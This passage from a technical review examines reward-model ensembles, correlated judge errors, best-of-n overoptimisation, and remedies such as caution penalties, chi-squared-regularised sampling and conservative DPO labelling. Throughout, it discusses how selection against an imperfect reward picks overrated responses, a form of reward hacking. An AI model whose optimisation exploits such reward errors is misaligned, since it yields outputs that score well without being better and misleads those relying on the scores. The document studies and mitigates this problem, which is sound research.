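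In two studies, judges' errors were correlated enough to make a panel equivalent to far fewer independent judges than it contained. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, and compared their verdicts with the majority of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labelling products for online shops, reports 2.6 effective votes from 21 judge configurations. The correlation between two judges' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so mixing families reduces the correlation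 but leaves much of it.

Those judges cast votes instead of giving reward scores. For reward models, Afrin and Shihab found that an ensemble of four from three families had an effective size of about 1.5. This estimate may be too low because they measured each model's error against another reward model, whose own noise enters all four measured errors and looks like shared error.

### Why the scores cannot reveal a shared error

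No cleverer statistic of the scores can solve this problem, as Afrin and Shihab show with a short proof. Write $e_i$ for model $i$'s whole error, so that $R_i = q + e_i$. Then take any quantity $h$ that varies between responses to a prompt and averages zero over them. Add it to the true quality and subtract it from every model's error:

$$R_i = q + e_i = (q + h) + (e_i - h)$$

If a response's true quality were lower and the error shared by all the models were higher by the same amount, every score would stay the same, and so would anything we compute from the scores, including their mean, minimum and variance. The scores are therefore compatible with many different accounts of which responses are good.

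In the example, the three models give response D scores of 3.0, 2.9 and 3.1. Its gold reward could be 3, in which case the scores are almost exact, or 0.5, in which case all three are about 2.5 too high. Distinguishing these cases requires either evidence from outside the ensemble, such as a human verdict or a checked answer, or an assumption about how the models err.

The outside measure of quality can be imperfect if a second one is available. Afrin and Shihab calculate the models' errors against each measure separately, then take the covariance between the two sets of results. This recovers the true covariance of the models' errors if the two measures' own errors are independent of each other and of the models' errors. In a simulation with a true variance of 0.625, a single noisy measure gave estimates of up to 1.63, while the pair gave about 0.62 at every noise level.

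Suitable pairs are hard to find in practice. The researchers compared two reward models, one based on Llama and the other on Mistral, a different model family. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one of them must have been a poor guide to quality on the open-ended prompts.

### How much error a search can find

The variance describes the error of a typical response. To allow for the winner's curse, Afrin and Shihab also bound the overstatement, meaning the amount by which the chosen response's mean score exceeds its quality. They assume that large errors are no more likely than under a normal distribution with variance $v$, a condition called sub-Gaussian. Apart from the prompt's constant, the expected overstatement among $n$ candidates is then at most

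$$\sqrt{2v\log n}$$

The proof starts from the fact that the chosen response's error, whatever its quality, cannot exceed the largest error among the candidates. Let $z_j$ be the error of the mean score for candidate $j$. For any positive number $t$, the exponential of $t$ times the largest error is no greater than the sum of $e^{t z_j}$ over all candidates. Under the sub-Gaussian assumption, each term of that sum has an expected value of at most $e^{t^2 v/2}$. Taking logarithms gives

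$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_j z_j\Big] \le \frac{\log n}{t} + \frac{t v}{2}$$

and the right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2\log n / v}$, which yields the bound.

With 32 candidates, the bound in the numerical example is 2.6 for a single model, 2.2 for the mean of five and 2.0 for the mean of infinitely many. With 12,500 candidates, the bounds are 4.3, 3.6 and 3.4. Going from five models to infinitely many lowers the bound by only 6%, because averaging does not reduce the error the models share.

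A similar argument limits how much worse the chosen response can be, on average, than the best candidate. The chosen response can outscore a better one only if its error exceeds the other's by at least the difference in quality, so the expected loss is at most $2\sqrt{2v\log n}$. Both results are upper bounds, so the actual loss can be far smaller. They also depend on the assumption about large errors, which a measured variance does not guarantee. If reward models occasionally overrate a response enormously, the bounds can be far too low.

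### An audit of every combination

Afrin and Shihab also tested the scoring formulas on real responses. They took five reward models, three built on Microsoft's DeBERTa and one each on Gemma and Mistral, and formed all 31 combinations of one to five models. A small language model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 answers to each problem from GSM8K, a school mathematics dataset. The researchers rated the quality of an answer as 1 if its final number was correct and 0 otherwise. They tested the formulas on 120 problems, after tuning them on separate ones.

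The counts for all five models and 32 candidates are the published averages multiplied by 120. The adjusted-weights rule sets the weights to minimise the variance of the combined error, and CARE is meant to model errors the judges share.

| Selection rule | Correct answers chosen, out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Best single reward model | 9 |
| CARE | 11 |
| Mean | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
| Mean − uncertainty penalty | 13 |
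| Mean with adjusted weights | 13 |

A perfect selector would have found 44. No rule differed reliably from the mean. The minimum and the uncertainty penalty each got one more problem right than the mean did, a difference of 0.8 percentage points (95% interval −1.7 to 4.2).

Using more models helped a little. The five-member ensemble selected correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than a single model, averaged over all choices of that model, with an interval from 0.3 to 5.8. It reduced overstatement more clearly, by 0.107 on the calibrated score scale. Less overstatement does not necessarily mean a better choice, because an ensemble can give a wrong answer a lower score and still select it.

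The test is too small and too narrow to establish whether conservative scoring helps. The generator solves only about 3% of items, and for most problems none of the 32 answers is correct, so a few chance successes decide the comparison. The test also covers only one task and one generator. The interval is consistent with either a modest advantage or a small disadvantage for conservative scoring.

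### Why conservative scores did better with noisy labels

Coste and colleagues earlier found that when a quarter of the labels were wrong, scoring by the ensemble's mean led to overoptimisation, while scoring by the minimum or with a variance penalty did not. Several differences between the experiments could explain why the audit and Eisenstein and colleagues' best-of-n results show so little advantage for conservative scoring.

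Label noise is the best-supported explanation. Random reversals follow no consistent pattern, so networks with different seeds can fit them in different ways, which would add individual errors that show up as disagreement between members. Coste and colleagues' measurements during PPO fit this account. The variance between members started much higher with noisy labels than with correct ones. It then grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimised the mean, but only by about 20% under the variance penalty.

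Conservative scoring may help less when reward models are trained on human labels, because annotators can share biases. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) trained four reward models on human preferences, each with a different seed. On held-out comparisons of helpfulness, the mean score was 55.0% accurate, the minimum 54.8% and the variance-penalised score 54.6%. This is weak evidence, because all three accuracies are close to chance and the test did not involve choosing among many responses.

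The number of candidates probably matters as well. Suppose one response in a thousand is wildly overestimated by a single reward model. A set of 32 candidates contains such a response only about 3% of the time, while a set of 12,500 contains about a dozen, so conservative scoring has much more to reject in the larger set. But the number of candidates alone does not explain the result, because with correct labels Coste and colleagues saw no overoptimisation when selecting by the ensemble's mean score, even from 12,500 candidates.

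Their reward models differed only in fine-tuning seed, so they should share more errors than the mix of model families in the audit. If diversity were the decisive factor, conservative scoring should have done better in the audit than in their experiments, but it did not.

The experiments also differ in what counts as quality. Coste and colleagues trained their proxies on the gold model's preference labels, so randomly flipping some labels was the only deliberate source of mismatch between the labels and the target. The audit used general-purpose reward models to find correct final numbers. If all five score a tidy-looking calculation highly whether or not its result is right, they share that error, and taking the minimum score cannot remove it.

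## Can best-of-n be made cautious without several reward models?

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block object that ensembles are often impractical, because reward models are expensive to train and organisations typically train only one per domain.

A developer with a single reward model can lower the scores of responses that look suspicious, or leave the scores unchanged and limit how much selection can raise a response's probability above what the policy gives it. A third option is to train several networks, or parts of networks, and merge them so that only one has to be run.

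### Merging several reward models into one

WARM, which Ramé and colleagues proposed in 2024, averages the weights of reward models trained under different conditions. The merged model is the same size as one of them and gives one score per response.

That score approximates the ensemble's mean but does not equal it exactly, because a deep network's output is not a linear function of its weights. Merging also removes the members' disagreement, so there is no minimum to take or variance to subtract. This may be a small loss when selecting among a few hundred candidates, since the mean did about as well as the conservative scores in the experiments above. Errors that all the merged models share remain after merging.

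Fu and Xue's UMM-RM creates diversity inside one network. They make eight copies of feed-forward layers in a fine-tuned language model. One copy processes every token with a fixed weight of 0.75, and a router sends each token to some of the other seven. After training the model on preference pairs, they average the copies back into a single layer, using weights tuned on 1,000 pairs.

Training took about two hours, compared with one hour for an ordinary reward model and four for an ensemble of four. The merged model scored a batch in 382 milliseconds, the same as a single model, while the ensemble needed 1,544.

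In PPO runs with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the variant that used six routed copies per token generally reached a higher gold reward than WARM or the ensemble under any of the three formulas, but its gold reward still declined after the peak. GPT-4.1 nano preferred the six-copy variant's answers on 22.0% of prompts and those of the ensemble's mean on 17.6%, with ties on the rest. The variant with four routed copies did worse than the mean, with its answers preferred on 11.8% of prompts and the mean's on 17.1%.

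Fu and Xue did not test best-of-n. Their gold model was also trained on the same preference data as the proxies, so it may share some of their errors. Because one copy supplies three quarters of each merged layer, it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from an ensemble-like effect.

### Estimating uncertainty from a single network

A developer with one reward model cannot measure disagreement between models, so an uncertainty penalty needs another way to estimate uncertainty. In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Yang and colleagues (2024) estimate it from the model's own weights. They start with a reward model trained with LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and learns a small addition to them. A Laplace approximation then puts a normal distribution over the added weights, centred on their trained values. The distribution is narrow in directions where a small change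 would worsen the fit to the preference data and wide where a change makes little difference. If a response's score varies a lot across weights drawn from this distribution, the data do not determine that score well.

*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) reports that the method reduces overoptimisation in best-of-n. But the sampled weights all lie close to one trained network, so they probably share many errors, as ensemble members from the same pretraining run do.

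Another measure uses only the vector of features $e$ that a reward model's output layer turns into a score. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, define the uncertainty of that score as

$$U = b\sqrt{e^\top M^{-1} e}, \qquad M = \lambda I + \sum_i e_i e_i^\top$$

where the sum runs over all responses in the preference data, and $b$ and $\lambda$ are constants. Suppose 1,000 training responses have only feature 1 and ten have only feature 2. Ignoring the constants, a new response with only feature 1 has an uncertainty of about 0.03, and one with only feature 2 has 0.32.

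The calculation requires little extra compute, because one can invert $M$ in advance. Zhang, Ton and colleagues used the measure in online reinforcement learning, but one could also use it to rank finished responses. The measure requires the embeddings of the reward model's training data, which someone using a downloaded reward model may not have.

### Caution: penalising unfamiliar responses

Yu, Wu and Block's method, called caution, needs prompts but no preference labels. It turns the bonus used in curiosity, an idea from reinforcement learning, into a penalty. Curiosity trains a predictor network on situations an agent has already encountered and gives the agent a bonus where the predictor does badly, because those situations are probably new.

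The policy first answers a set of training prompts, and the frozen reward model processes these typical responses. A smaller network $P$ then learns to reproduce the reward model's hidden features $T$, taken from its tenth layer. When best-of-n later compares candidates, it subtracts the predictor's error from each score:

$$R_{\text{caution}}(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) - \lambda\,\lVert P(x,y) - T(x,y)\rVert^2$$

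A large error suggests that the response is unlike those the policy usually writes. The researchers rescale both terms to a mean of zero and a variance of one. In their experiments with different values of $\lambda$, 0 means using only the reward model and 1 means using only the penalty, so $\lambda$ there seems to be the penalty's weight in a weighted average, not a multiplier as in the formula. The paper gives the default $\lambda$ as 0.2 in one place and 0.8 in another. The main results match the run with 0.8, in which the penalty would count four times as much as the reward.

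The policy was Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the reward model was an open model from the OpenAssistant project (OASST). The predictor learned only from answers to GSM8K training problems. The researchers tested it on other GSM8K problems, on the harder mathematics problems of MATH-500 and on BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Each cell below gives the highest accuracy at any $n$ up to 512, followed by the accuracy at $n = 512$.

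| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removes most of the decline in accuracy. The paper describes accuracy as improving monotonically with $n$, but it falls 1.5 percentage points from its peak. The paper also reports a 15.5% improvement over the reward model's final accuracy, but this compares caution's peak with the reward model's accuracy at 512 candidates. Caution is ahead by 9.6 percentage points when both use 512 candidates.

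### Why the penalty does well alone

The penalty alone does nearly as well as the combination on GSM8K and better on the other two benchmarks, although it does not estimate quality. The predictor was trained without preference labels or reference answers, on the policy's wrong answers as well as its right ones. Choosing the response with the smallest prediction error means choosing the most typical one, and on these tasks typical responses were more often correct than those the reward model scored highest.

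On BigBench-Hard, giving the reward model's score any weight worsens the result at large $n$. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) explains how this can happen even if correct answers score higher on average. With many candidates, the winner comes from the upper tail of the scores, so the result depends on whether correct or incorrect answers dominate there.

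Suppose the scores of correct answers average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and those of incorrect answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 2. A correct answer then scores above 1 half of the time, and an incorrect one 31% of the time. But only about one correct answer in 32,000 scores above 5, compared with one incorrect answer in 161. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a large number of samples therefore favours incorrect answers.

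Caution can reduce this effect if the overrated answers are unfamiliar. It could even catch an error that every member of an ensemble shares, because it uses information that the members' scores do not contain. All three reward models scored the bad response D from the previous section near 3, but caution would penalise D if its features were unusual. If D looked like the policy's ordinary answers, best-of-n with caution would also select it.

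Some of the benefit may come from formatting. In the paper's examples, the policy is told to end with its numerical answer after a row of hash signs. On one problem, the reward model's top choice among 1,000 responses was a long calculation that confused two people's laundry and left out the required ending. The penalty moved it to 996th place. On another problem, a short, correct and properly formatted answer rose from 976th place to first. Yu and colleagues write that on easier problems most responses contain the right answer but not all follow the format, and that the penalty filters out those that don't. If so, part of the accuracy gain comes from following the required format, which a simple check could also enforce.

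Format may also explain the very low accuracies on MATH-500, which the paper does not explicitly explain. Selection by the reward model cannot be the main cause, because the peak over all $n$ was only 11.5%, so single responses ($n = 1$), which involve no selection, must have scored about that or less. The problems are hard for a model of this size, and sampling at a temperature of 1 makes its answers more varied and some of them worse. The limit of 1,024 tokens may have cut off some solutions, although the researchers had raised it from 500 to avoid this. If they also kept the GSM8K instruction, which asks for a number, a grader could have rejected correct answers that were fractions or algebraic expressions. The results do not separate these causes, so the MATH-500 figures are weak evidence that cautious scoring selects better reasoning.

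The paper's baselines do not include majority voting, which returns the most common final answer. Comparing it with caution would help, because majority voting also favours typical answers but needs neither a reward model nor a predictor.

### What the predictor has to learn

Random network distillation, the older technique that inspired caution, trains the predictor to copy a network with random weights. Yu and colleagues tried this on GSM8K with the same range of settings. At $\lambda = 0.8$ and 512 candidates, accuracy was 71.2% with the reward model alone, 74.9% with random targets, and 81.0% with the reward model's features as targets. Random targets slowed the decline somewhat, but their peak accuracy was 78.1%, below the reward model's peak of 78.9%. The researchers conclude that novelty is useful only when measured in features that matter to the task.

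A predictor that copies these features more accurately does not work better. Two predictors with the reward model's full architecture had a reconstruction error of 0.127 and reached 78.4% and 80.2% at 512 candidates. Four simpler ones had errors of 0.24 to 0.28 and reached 81.3% to 82.2%. The researchers say this is because a strong predictor also reproduces the features of unfamiliar responses, so its error no longer distinguishes them from familiar ones.

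They also prove that caution beats best-of-n in a simplified linear model. Each response is a vector of features drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. The true reward depends linearly on a few of these features. The learned reward weights those correctly but also gives weight to irrelevant features. The predictor trains on responses in which the irrelevant features are zero, so its error on a new response grows with the size of that response's irrelevant features.

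Let $s$ be the spread of the learned reward's irrelevant part divided by the spread of the true reward. On average, best-of-n then obtains this fraction of the best true reward among the candidates:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}$$

For $s = 1$ that is 71%. If $\lambda$ is large enough, the expected shortfall from caution is bounded independently of $n$. The best available reward grows roughly like $\sqrt{2\log n}$, so the fraction of it lost to caution tends to zero as $n$ grows.

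In the theorem, best-of-n obtains a constant share of a growing reward, so its true reward keeps rising rather than declining as it does in the experiments. Cautious selection does better in the theorem because it misses fewer gains.

The proof's assumptions are also favourable to caution. It assumes that the learned reward makes no errors on familiar features, which is hard to reconcile with BigBench-Hard. It treats relevant and irrelevant features as uncorrelated, although a feature such as length can correlate with quality. It also assumes that the predictor's training data contain no irrelevant features, whereas in the GSM8K experiment the predictor learned from the policy's ordinary responses, the same kind it later ranked. A linear predictor trained on the same distribution as the candidates would learn to copy the target everywhere, and its error would vanish.

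### Limiting how far selection moves from the policy

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, do not try to identify suspicious responses. They assume only that the reward model is accurate on average over the policy's own responses. Its mean squared error is

$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(\hat r(x,y) - r^*(x,y))^2\big]$$

where $r^*$ is the true reward. A small $\varepsilon$ still allows large errors on rare responses. Selection becomes dangerous when it makes these responses much more common. If it turns $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ into a new distribution $\pi$, the average error on the selected responses satisfies

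$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,|\hat r - r^*| \le \sqrt{C^{\pi}\,\varepsilon^2}, \qquad C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

This follows from writing the left-hand side as an average over $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, with each error multiplied by $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. A response with probability $p$ appears among $n$ draws with probability at most $np$, so best-of-n can make no response more than $n$ times as likely. The average error under best-of-n is therefore at most $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$, a bound that grows with $n$.

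The same quantity $C$ describes coverage. Suppose a good policy always gives one particular answer, and the reference policy gives it 1% of the time. Then $C = 100$ for the good policy, and one needs about 100 draws to expect to see the answer once. Huang and colleagues measure regret, which is how far a method's expected true reward falls short of such a good policy's. For rewards between 0 and 1 and sufficiently large $n$, they show that, up to a constant factor,

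$$\text{regret of best-of-}n \;\lesssim\; \frac{C\log(1/\varepsilon)}{n} + \sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$$

As the number of samples increases, the first term shrinks because the samples are more likely to include a good response, while the second grows because the highest-scoring response is more likely to be one the reward model overrates.

With $C = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the two terms are equal at about 460 candidates, where each is 0.22. At 10,000 candidates, the second term is 1, which is the whole range of the reward. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the regret grows like $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$, so a better proof could not remove the second term from the general bound. However, these are worst cases, with errors concentrated on rare responses.

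### Inference-time pessimism

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the amount of sampling from the degree of caution. It aims for the distribution $p$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\chi^2}(p\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad D_{\chi^2}(p\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \tfrac12\,(C^{p} - 1)$$

The chi-squared divergence in this formula penalises the same quantity that limits the reward model's average error. It penalises extreme changes much more heavily than the KL divergence does. If selection makes a response 1,000 times as likely, the average in $C^p$ weights that response by 1,000, while the KL divergence weights it by only $\log 1000 \approx 6.9$. The same group had earlier used chi-squared regularisation in a variant of DPO.

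The best distribution has a simple form:

$$p(y\mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\cdot\max\left\{0,\ \frac{\hat r(x,y) - \nu}{\beta}\right\}$$

where the threshold $\nu$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Responses that score below $\nu$ have no chance, and above it the factor rises in a straight line with the score.

The algorithm approximates this distribution in two steps. It first draws $n$ responses, scores them and finds the $\nu$ for which their factors average one. It then uses rejection sampling, going through a set of draws one at a time and returning the first it accepts. The probability of accepting a draw is its factor divided by the largest possible factor. If no draw is accepted, the theoretical version returns one extra draw, while in one set of experiments the researchers used best-of-n instead.

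Suppose a policy produces four responses equally often, with scores of 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0. With $\beta = 0.2$, the threshold is 0.4 and the factors are 0, 0, 1 and 3. Rejection sampling always accepts the response that scores 1.0 and accepts the one that scores 0.6 a third of the time. With enough draws, it returns the first 75% of the time and the second 25% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, it can return any of the four responses, and it returns the top one 39% of the time. With $\beta = 0.05$, it returns only the top response, as in best-of-n.

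The largest possible factor keeps the guarantee from getting worse as $n$ grows. Suppose the policy writes a badly overrated response once in 10,000 draws, and that response has the highest score. Best-of-100,000 would almost certainly return it. If the largest factor is 3, the ideal chi-squared distribution gives it a probability of at most 3 in 10,000. More draws only bring the algorithm closer to this distribution, which $\beta$ fixes in advance.

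For large enough $n$, the regret is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2} + \beta C + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}$$

In the bound, $\beta C$ is the regret from too much caution and $\varepsilon^2/\beta$ is the regret from too little. They are equal at $\beta = \varepsilon/\sqrt{C}$, where the bound is proportional to $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$. In the numerical example, this gives 0.10, compared with 0.22 for best-of-n, and takes on the order of 1,000 draws. Huang and colleagues prove that no method limited to sampling and scoring can guarantee a regret smaller than $\tfrac14\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$ in every case. Choosing the ideal $\beta$ requires knowing $C$ and $\varepsilon$, and developers usually know neither.

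They call the method scaling-monotonic, but the term describes the guarantee, not necessarily every measured curve. As they note, performance can fall as $n$ increases if it starts above the bound, but it will not fall below it.

### Simpler ways to soften the choice

Soft best-of-n, described in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), also draws a response at random instead of always taking the top scorer. It picks each of the $n$ candidates with probability proportional to $e^{\hat r/\lambda}$. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, this becomes ordinary best-of-n. For a fixed $\lambda$ and growing $n$, it approaches the best policy under a KL penalty, which has the same exponential reweighting that DPO starts from. With the four responses above and $\lambda = 0.2$, the top response has a probability of 86% and the next one 12%.

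Exponential weights limit rare, overrated responses less than chi-squared regularisation does. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a penalty weight of 0.1, exponential weights can multiply a response's probability by as much as $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, while chi-squared regularisation limits the factor to the order of ten. Huang and colleagues note that the KL-regularised policy can miss their optimal guarantee whatever its penalty weight. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) studies soft best-of-n and a version of best-of-n that draws the number of candidates from a Poisson distribution.

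*Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues, 2024) reports that adding a KL term to best-of-n did not help in most cases, likely in part because best-of-n already keeps the KL divergence small. A term that favours responses similar to the other candidates worked better. The paper shows that this term corresponds to a Wasserstein distance from the reference policy, which measures how far one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other.

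The similarity term resembles caution because it gives each candidate a bonus for being typical. It needs no trained predictor, but it requires comparing every pair of candidates, about 131,000 pairs for 512 responses.

Such limits can matter with few candidates. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) cites an AlpacaFarm experiment with 25% label noise in which best-of-n got worse beyond 16 candidates.

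### Are limits on the distribution too conservative?

Yu, Wu and Block argue that chi-squared regularisation is too conservative in practice because it restricts all departures from the policy, including those towards rare responses that really are better. They add that it struggles to beat best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$. Block also co-wrote the paper they criticise.

That paper's results allow a partial test. Huang and colleagues used Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, as the policy and tried four reward models of increasing size. The MMLU questions come from the mathematics and chemistry parts of that multiple-choice exam. Each cell gives the percentage improvement in accuracy over the policy's ordinary answers, first for InferenceTimePessimism, then for best-of-n with 8,192 candidates.

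| Task | OASST, 1.4 billion | Gemma-RM, 2 billion | Llama-RM, 3 billion | ArmoRM, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.9 / −5.6 | 5.6 / 4.1 | 12.0 / 12.1 | 12.4 / 13.1 |
| MMLU | −0.7 / −5.6 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 21.1 / 16.2 |
| MATH | 3.4 / 3.3 | 18.4 / 15.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

InferenceTimePessimism is ahead in eight of the twelve comparisons and less than one point behind in the other four. Many of the differences are within the margins of error, which are around four to six points on MMLU and MATH. There is therefore no sign in these results that the limit loses large gains when the reward model is good. This is partly because the researchers chose the best $\beta$ for each case, and a small $\beta$ brings the method close to best-of-n. They did not similarly choose the best $n$ for best-of-n, so the second part of the objection can't be settled from this table.

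The objection fits the OASST results on GSM8K better. There the limit prevents a 5.6% loss but barely improves on ordinary answers. With a reward model from the same project but a different policy, caution did better than best-of-n at its peak. Yu and colleagues also compared the two methods directly on GSM8K and found caution more robust, though they show this only as curves for one task. Adding chi-squared regularisation to caution left its stability about the same.

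The objection is also right that the two methods use different information. InferenceTimePessimism gives two responses with equal scores the same factor, even if one is ordinary and the other is nonsense in a style absent from the reward model's training data. Caution can distinguish them, but it depends on unfamiliar responses being the overrated ones, and outside the linear model it has no guarantee comparable to InferenceTimePessimism's.

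Tasks with only right and wrong answers may not be the best way to compare the methods. The ideal policy for such a task keeps the reference policy's correct answers and drops the rest. This makes every correct answer more likely by the same factor, so the policy's average factor $C$ equals its largest one. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$ is close to optimal when the two are equal, and they suspect this is why the methods score so similarly. They expect a clearer difference when the quality of a whole proof counts as well as its final answer.

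The answer also depends on how success is measured. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) compares methods by how often their response beats another policy's, not by average reward. Best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$ is optimal by that standard, but it still overoptimises when $n$ is too large. The paper proposes another regularised version of best-of-n that prevents overoptimisation without rejection sampling.

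## How can an ensemble supply the labels or targets for DPO?

Plain DPO trains on labelled pairs of responses, so an ensemble of reward models can influence it through the data before training begins. A developer can relabel the pairs with a conservative score, drop pairs on which the members disagree, or replace the hard label with a probability. The developer can also change the loss so that the policy learns the size of a reward difference as well as its direction.

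All of these options need scores only for a fixed set of responses. With an ensemble of five reward models, scoring them takes five passes over the dataset before training, and no reward model has to run while the policy trains.

### Choosing a pair from several samples

The responses in each pair often come from the model being trained. In *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of Japanese language models, the fine-tuned model writes four responses to each prompt, and a single judge model, gpt-oss-120b, scores them, in most cases from 1 to 10 for helpfulness. The highest-scoring response becomes the preferred one and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one. *BEACON* (2025) includes a version of this method that scores 16 responses with a reward model and leaves out any prompt whose responses all get the same score.

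When a DPO pair consists of the highest- and lowest-scoring of n responses, the winner's curse applies twice. The top response is probably overrated and the bottom one underrated. If all the responses were equally good and their scores differed only by normally distributed noise, the gap between top and bottom would average 2.1 standard deviations with four responses and 3.5 with 16. DPO would still train the model to prefer the top response, even though the gap was entirely error.

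Caution therefore requires a low estimate for the winner and a high estimate for the loser. With worst-case aggregation, the winner is the response with the highest minimum score, and the loser is the one with the lowest maximum. Using the minimum to choose the loser as well would be a mistake. Suppose three models score one response at 2, 2 and −3 and another at 0, 0 and 0. The first response has the lower minimum and would become the loser, although two of the three models prefer it, whereas using the maximum makes the second response the loser.

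An experiment with a single reward model suggests that the choice of loser matters. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) selected seven responses per prompt: the highest- and lowest-scoring ones, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. It then trained a separate policy on each of the 21 possible pairings. A loser two standard deviations below the mean worked better than the lowest-scoring response. This may be because the lowest score is often an underestimate, or because the lowest-scoring response is so plainly broken that the policy learns little from rejecting it. The experiment does not separate the two explanations.

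### Penalising the difference instead of each response

Lowering each response's score separately can reverse a label on which every model agrees. Suppose three reward models score two responses as follows.

| | Members' scores | Mean | Variance | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | 4, 1, 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| $y_2$ | 1.5, 0.9, 0.9 | 1.10 | 0.08 | 1.06 |
| $y_1 - y_2$ | 2.5, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.28 | 0.26 |

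All three models score $y_1$ higher than $y_2$. The variance penalty nevertheless puts $y_2$ ahead, 1.06 to 1.00, because the first model's especially high score for $y_1$ counts as uncertainty about it. Relabelling with the penalised scores would train the policy towards the response that every reward model scores lower.

The last row first takes each model's difference and then applies the penalty. The result is 0.26, which is above zero, so $y_1$ keeps its label. The two procedures differ because the models' scores for the two responses move together:

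$$\operatorname{Var}(R_{y_1} - R_{y_2}) = \operatorname{Var}(R_{y_1}) + \operatorname{Var}(R_{y_2}) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(R_{y_1}, R_{y_2})$$

Here the covariance is 0.4, because the first model gives the highest score to both responses. Penalising each response separately ignores this covariance. Using the difference between the two responses' scores under each model also removes that model's constant for the prompt, so the models no longer need a common zero point, although they still need comparable scales.

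Ranking responses by their minimum score can't reverse a unanimous preference. If every model scores $y_1$ above $y_2$, then the model that gives $y_1$ its lowest score gives $y_2$ a still lower one, so $y_2$ has the lower minimum. But a rule that compares a low estimate for the winner with a high estimate for the loser can reject such a pair. In the example, $y_1$ has a minimum of 1 and $y_2$ a maximum of 1.5, so this rule would not accept $y_1$ as the winner. When there are many samples, computing the penalised difference for every possible pair can avoid the problem and needs no new scores.

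A penalised difference can also be used to decide when to drop a pair. With a penalty weight of 0.5, the penalised difference in favour of $y_2$ is −0.90 − 0.64 = −1.54, so only the label for $y_1$ passes. With a weight above about 0.70, neither label passes, and the cautious choice is to leave the pair out. That may be too strict here, since the models disagree only about how much better $y_1$ is. DPO's hard labels record only which response is preferred, so the share of models that prefer $y_1$ may be a better test for keeping the pair.

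### Dropping pairs and softening labels

Existing labels are also worth checking. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compared the labels in open DPO datasets with the scores of an independent reward model. In most task categories, the reward model scored the rejected response higher than the chosen one in a noticeable share of pairs. The paper recommends filtering with reward scores, though a disagreement does not show whether the label or the reward model is wrong.

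*Less is More* (2025) comes closest to filtering by agreement. Its method, BeeS, gives a pair low priority if any source of reward assigns it a small margin. The sources include external reward models and the implicit rewards of policies already trained with DPO. The margins from these two kinds of source correlate only weakly, and some pairs with a large positive implicit margin have a strongly negative external one. Requiring a good margin from every source therefore removes pairs that filtering by a single source would keep.

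Strict filtering has drawbacks. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) proves, in an idealised analysis, that a step of DPO leaves the probability of a high-reward response unchanged if that response is absent from the data. A real network shares its weights across responses, so training on one response also affects others. Still, a filter that keeps only pairs with an obvious winner may discard comparisons between two very good responses, which could be the most useful ones for improving a strong policy. It would also keep wrong labels caused by an error that all the members share.

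Soft labels keep the uncertain pairs but ask for less from them. Let $q$ be the probability that $y_1$ is better, and let $m = \hat r_\theta(x,y_1) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_2)$ be the difference between the implicit rewards. The loss for the pair becomes

$$-\,q\log\sigma(m) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-m)$$

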